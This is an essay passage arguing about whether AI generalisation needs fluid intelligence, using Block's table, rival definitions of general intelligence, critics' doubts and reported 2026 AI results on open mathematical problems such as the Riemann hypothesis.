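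The machine shows that good behaviour alone doesn't prove that a system is working anything out. Every conversation is familiar to it, so it isn't a counterexample to the first premise. It also couldn't exist. If a tester sends 100 messages and picks each from only 1,000 possibilities, the table needs 1,000^100 = 10^300 entries, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Any real system that copes with so much variety has to compute most of its answers from something far shorter than the table. The table's size therefore makes the first premise true of answers, but it doesn't settle whether the system computes them with one rule, a large stock of rules, or a way of inventing rules.

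A cautious agent can handle everything unfamiliar with a single stored response, which is to stop and ask. For the customer-service agent, 6% of steps are new, each task has 50 steps, and one mistake ruins the task. If the agent notices every new step and asks a person what to do, it will ask three questions per task on average and never fail. If it notices only 90% of new steps and gets the rest wrong, it will fail 26% of its tasks.

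Noticing that a case is unfamiliar is therefore a large part of the problem, and models can fail at it too. Lv and colleagues' agents learned to refuse impossible tasks only after practising on similar ones. Stopping also counts as success only in jobs that can wait for an answer, such as making a bank transfer, and not in jobs like flying an aircraft.

### True by definition

The second premise is true by definition if fluid intelligence means the ability to solve problems without a learned solution. It is a testable claim only if fluid intelligence means a single ability. It could then be false, because a model might handle a wide range of cases with many separate methods. So far, the evidence for a single ability in language models is limited.

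The third premise also depends on a definition. In Ryle's broad sense, nearly all intelligent action involves some improvisation, including action in unfamiliar situations. In the narrower sense, a system improvises only if it has to respond while the situation is still unfolding. A model working on a mathematical proof can abandon a hundred attempts and lose only computing time, because the problem doesn't change. If it finds a proof unlike anything in its training data, it has generalised without improvising. So generalisation doesn't in itself require improvisation, although some tasks do.

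### General intelligence as all or nothing

One view put forward in 2023 would give the second premise real content by treating general intelligence as a property that a system either has or lacks, like Turing-completeness. A computer is Turing-complete if it could run any program, given enough time and memory. Very simple machines can meet this standard, and a machine that falls just short can't run some programs at all.

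On this view, a mind with general intelligence can model any kind of system it comes across and use the model to plan. People can do this partly by grouping things together, such as by thinking about a market, which follows rules of its own, instead of thousands of separate traders. Any agent in a world much larger than itself would need the same ability, because it can't know in advance what kinds of things it will have to understand.

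The view's author thought language models lacked this property. If a prompt gives the value of a variable called "vulpnftj", a model can use the name correctly even though it has probably never encountered it. The proposed explanation is that training has given the model a slot for variable names, which it fills with the new one. It also has slots for more abstract things, such as kinds of equation, styles of writing and types of game, and it can combine them in an enormous number of ways. But it can't make new slots, so its intelligence is entirely crystallised.

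The analogy with Turing-completeness is weak in one respect, because Turing-completeness concerns what a machine could do with unlimited time and memory, not how well it does anything in practice. General-purpose computers have been Turing-complete for decades, apart from their limited memory, but that hasn't made them good planners. A mind may need to pass some similar threshold, but passing it might not make much difference.

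A steady improvement can also produce an abrupt gain in ability, so such a gain doesn't require an all-or-nothing property. Suppose each problem that a system solves gives it the means to solve r more, on average. One solution then leads to 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r), solutions in total, counting itself. That is 2 if r is 0.5, 10 if r is 0.9 and 100 if r is 0.99, and there is no limit once r reaches 1. A steady improvement in r would therefore look like a sudden breakthrough. The ARC-AGI-3 scores rose very fast in 2026, but they passed through intermediate values, which fits a fast, continuous improvement at least as well as an all-or-nothing change.

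The view is also hard to test. Its author admitted that success at a new game would prove little, because the game might be close to others in the training data, and suggested that inventing a new field of science would be clear proof. Most people would fail that test, although the view counts people as generally intelligent.

### Training on nearly everything

The rival view is that broad enough training leaves little outside the training distribution. A large model's training text covers most concepts that people have written about, and developers keep looking for tasks their models can't do and making training material for those tasks. On this view, a model doesn't need a general ability to handle unfamiliar cases, because it will meet fewer and fewer of them. Lv and colleagues' agent is a small example, since it coped with most disturbances once it had practised on similar ones.

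This is roughly how developers improve their models, and it works for many tasks. But somebody has to find each gap before developers can fill it, and some gaps arise only after a model's release.

A more basic difficulty is that broad training can't explain where an idea came from the first time. People 30,000 years ago had no books about steel or microchips, yet their descendants produced all of science and technology without training data from outside. Even if each invention was only a small step, a system that advances this way has to be able to take each step and keep the result, which requires more than a broad education.

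### Three doubts about discovery

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of these views, because nobody has published a solution, so a model can't have learned one from published text. A proof checker such as Lean can also determine whether the model's answer is right. Before the largest results of 2026, three writers had doubted that language models could do this kind of work, or some part of it.

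In a podcast interview recorded in February 2026, Jeremy Howard, who helped to invent modern language models in 2018, said that models are good at combining things they have learned but can't move outside their training distribution. His example was a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run) that Claude had written in the language Rust. He regarded it as a translation of existing compilers into a new style. Mathematicians had told him that AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős similarly combined closely related things that people had already worked out. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew how far models could get this way, because there are so many ways to combine what is in the training data.

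In *Mean Articulation Machines*, a *Strategy Science* paper with a 2025 manuscript number, McBride argues that language models cannot make scientific breakthroughs because of how they work. A model gives high probabilities to the most common patterns in its training data, and the software that picks each token usually ignores the least probable ones. According to McBride, this filters out the rare and unexpected formulations that new ideas often depend on.

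That argument does not distinguish unlikely tokens from unlikely texts. Suppose a model writes a proof of 1,000 tokens and gives each one a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole proof is 0.9^1000, or about 1 in 6 × 10^45, so no training text is likely to contain it. Yet the model never had to pick an improbable token. A new proof can consist entirely of steps that follow naturally from the previous ones. Reinforcement learning also rewards correct answers, regardless of how often people have written anything similar.

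*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes a more limited claim, based on Einstein's account of discovery, in which a scientist makes an intuitive jump from experience to axioms and then deduces their consequences. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly do the deduction for general relativity, by proving theorems from premises that someone else had chosen. But the paper calls models "structurally incapable" of abduction, the jump to new premises. Zahavy suggests that to make this jump, models would need to reason from a simulation of the physical world.

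A proof of a famous conjecture would therefore count against McBride, and also against Howard if its ideas were not closely related. It wouldn't refute Zahavy, who expected models to become good at proofs.

### The results of 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, which nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

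Much larger results followed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December, either by AI systems or by people with a lot of help from AI. From 1992 to 2025, mathematicians had resolved fewer than 32 in total, and never more than four in a year.

djbinder found no support for the idea that AI mostly finds counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had obtained over the previous decade. A large share of counterexamples could have been a reason to play down the AI results, because a single counterexample can disprove a general claim, and a fast machine might find one by trying many cases without much understanding.

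The figure was similar for the 372 problems in OpenAI's release of 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%.

Proofs can also come from very large searches. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) describes how OpenAI solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The successful group of about 10,000 concurrent agents reached a solution in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is about 100 years of work for a single agent. Groups of agents explored different versions of the problem, and a result about a simpler set of equations helped with the main one.

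But most of the October results needed nothing like this. OpenAI attributes almost all of them to one agent working from one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the average computing cost per result at $100 to $1,000.

The results are less impressive as evidence of reliability. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and made progress on 9% of them, with about 6% counted as fully solved. Those rates are remarkable for problems that people had failed to solve, but the necessity argument is about *reliable* success. Here a proof checker or a careful reader can discard the failures, whereas an agent that has to act on its first idea can't filter out its mistakes this way.

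It can also be hard to tell what was new to a model. Shepherd mentions a dispute in which the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether his private sessions with OpenAI's coding agent had informed the company's Navier–Stokes work. If they had, part of the route to the solution wouldn't have been new to the system. This worry is unlikely to apply to all 372 problems, which come from many different fields.

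Another concern is selection, since people might call a problem a great test of intelligence only after AI has solved it, and ignore the ones it can't solve. The Riemann hypothesis is the best counterexample. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who points out that people had named it in advance as a warning sign more often than any other challenge. A week before the proof, forecasters still didn't expect one until 2035.

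### How new the methods are

The best evidence about the ideas in these proofs concerns the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which OpenAI's model proved in the October release. The zeros of the zeta function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis places all the zeros that matter on the centre line of a certain strip. The October proof rules them out of the outer eighth of the strip on each side. Mathematicians had previously ruled them out of only a narrowing sliver at the edge.

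Specialists have worked through this proof, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof introduced no new concepts. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it partly relied on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Leech and colleagues note that the proof does contain a new sieve (a method for picking out numbers such as primes), but the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

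This supports half of Howard's description, since the model did combine things people had already worked out. But mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, and they were wrong. So even experts may be unable to tell beforehand whether a problem requires invention or only a combination nobody has tried. This makes it hard to argue that some class of problems is out of reach because it needs a new idea.

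The other half of his description, that the combined ideas are closely related, fits the later results badly. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart", and he called both solutions deeply creative. The trick was in the literature, but the model had to recognise that it would help on two problems where nobody had used it.

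The model can also avoid an obstacle that has held people up. One problem in the release is to determine whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. Leech and colleagues explain that the version for fractions stayed open because nobody could find the right kind of formula to define the whole numbers among the fractions. The model's proof doesn't use such a formula. In October, the proof still depended on two other results from the release that nobody had confirmed.

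Opinions differ on how novel this work is. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers, while Leech and colleagues report someone else's verdict that the originality of the quasi-Riemann proof was "nothing much". Both can be right, since a clever idea may be a new way to use an old concept. Aaronson was also giving a general impression of papers that few people had yet had time to read.

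The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is much harder to judge. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who released it, did not publish a human-readable version. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a written version would be about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge thinks most of it is probably unnecessary. The proof's length is therefore no guide to how deep its ideas are.

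*Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on the mathematician Frank Calegari's blog, compares the proof to a book found in a library of every possible book. People can now start trying to read the book. Like Block's table, such a library contains every answer without having any intelligence. But nobody could find a proof there by picking books at random, so the search must have had very good guidance. Mathematicians will learn whether that guidance included new concepts only by reading the proof.

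### Choosing questions and definitions

People posed nearly all of the problems that AI solved in 2026. Nicholas Williams, another mathematician in Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are. Finding good conjectures is closer to Zahavy's jump, and AI's solutions to existing problems are little evidence of whether it can do that.

One early sign suggests that AI may be able to do more than solve the problems it is given. Woit (2026) reports in *The Singularity* that on 7 December Alpöge announced solutions to a long list of major problems in number theory. Alpöge wrote that the key was finding "the right definition", after which everything was ready. A definition that makes many old problems solvable is the sort of new concept that the quasi-Riemann proof lacked. If the model found it, that would be strong evidence against Howard's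 account. But Woit couldn't find the definition in any form, so nobody else can yet tell how new it is.

Even this wouldn't settle the question for Zahavy's main example, Einstein. A mathematician can test a definition by checking whether the proofs work, but Einstein's premises had to be true of the physical world, and he had few observations to work from.

However, the claim that models have no mechanism for forming explanatory hypotheses is too strong. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6.2 Astra had to guess hidden rules from a few observations, then test and revise them, which is abduction on a small scale. Zahavy could reply that the guesses used familiar concepts, such as keys and exits, whereas general relativity needed new ones. But the difference would then be one of degree, depending on how far a model can go beyond familiar concepts, and nobody has measured this for physics.

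### How much data a model needs

In an interview published on 25 November 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he called a very fundamental problem. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what models can do.

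Part of the claim concerns how much data a model needs to reach a given level of skill. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over 70 years would read about 3 billion words, or perhaps 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek's larger V4 model was trained on about 8,000 times as many tokens. The comparison leaves out evolution and everything people learn without reading, but for some skills, such as driving, people clearly need far less practice than models do.

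The other part concerns how a model and a person compare on unfamiliar tasks when they are equally good at familiar ones. If the model does worse, its skill carries over less well than the person's, however much data it was trained on. The results of 2026 bear on this part. Models that solve open problems and learn new games in about as few moves as people are no longer dramatically worse in those areas, though they still make mistakes when easy questions are changed slightly.

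The mathematical results don't contradict the first part. A model may have practised on millions of problems with checkable answers before it proved anything new, which is more practice than any mathematician has had. So a model can generalise far beyond its training data and still be a very inefficient learner.

Whether generalisation requires fluid intelligence, in Chollet's sense of learning efficiently, depends partly on whether more data is available. Where developers can easily generate practice problems and check the answers, they can make up for slow learning with more data. Neither a doctor nor a model can do that for a disease with only 40 recorded patients. A model may already have learned a lot of relevant biology, but it has to learn whatever is peculiar to the disease from those 40 cases.
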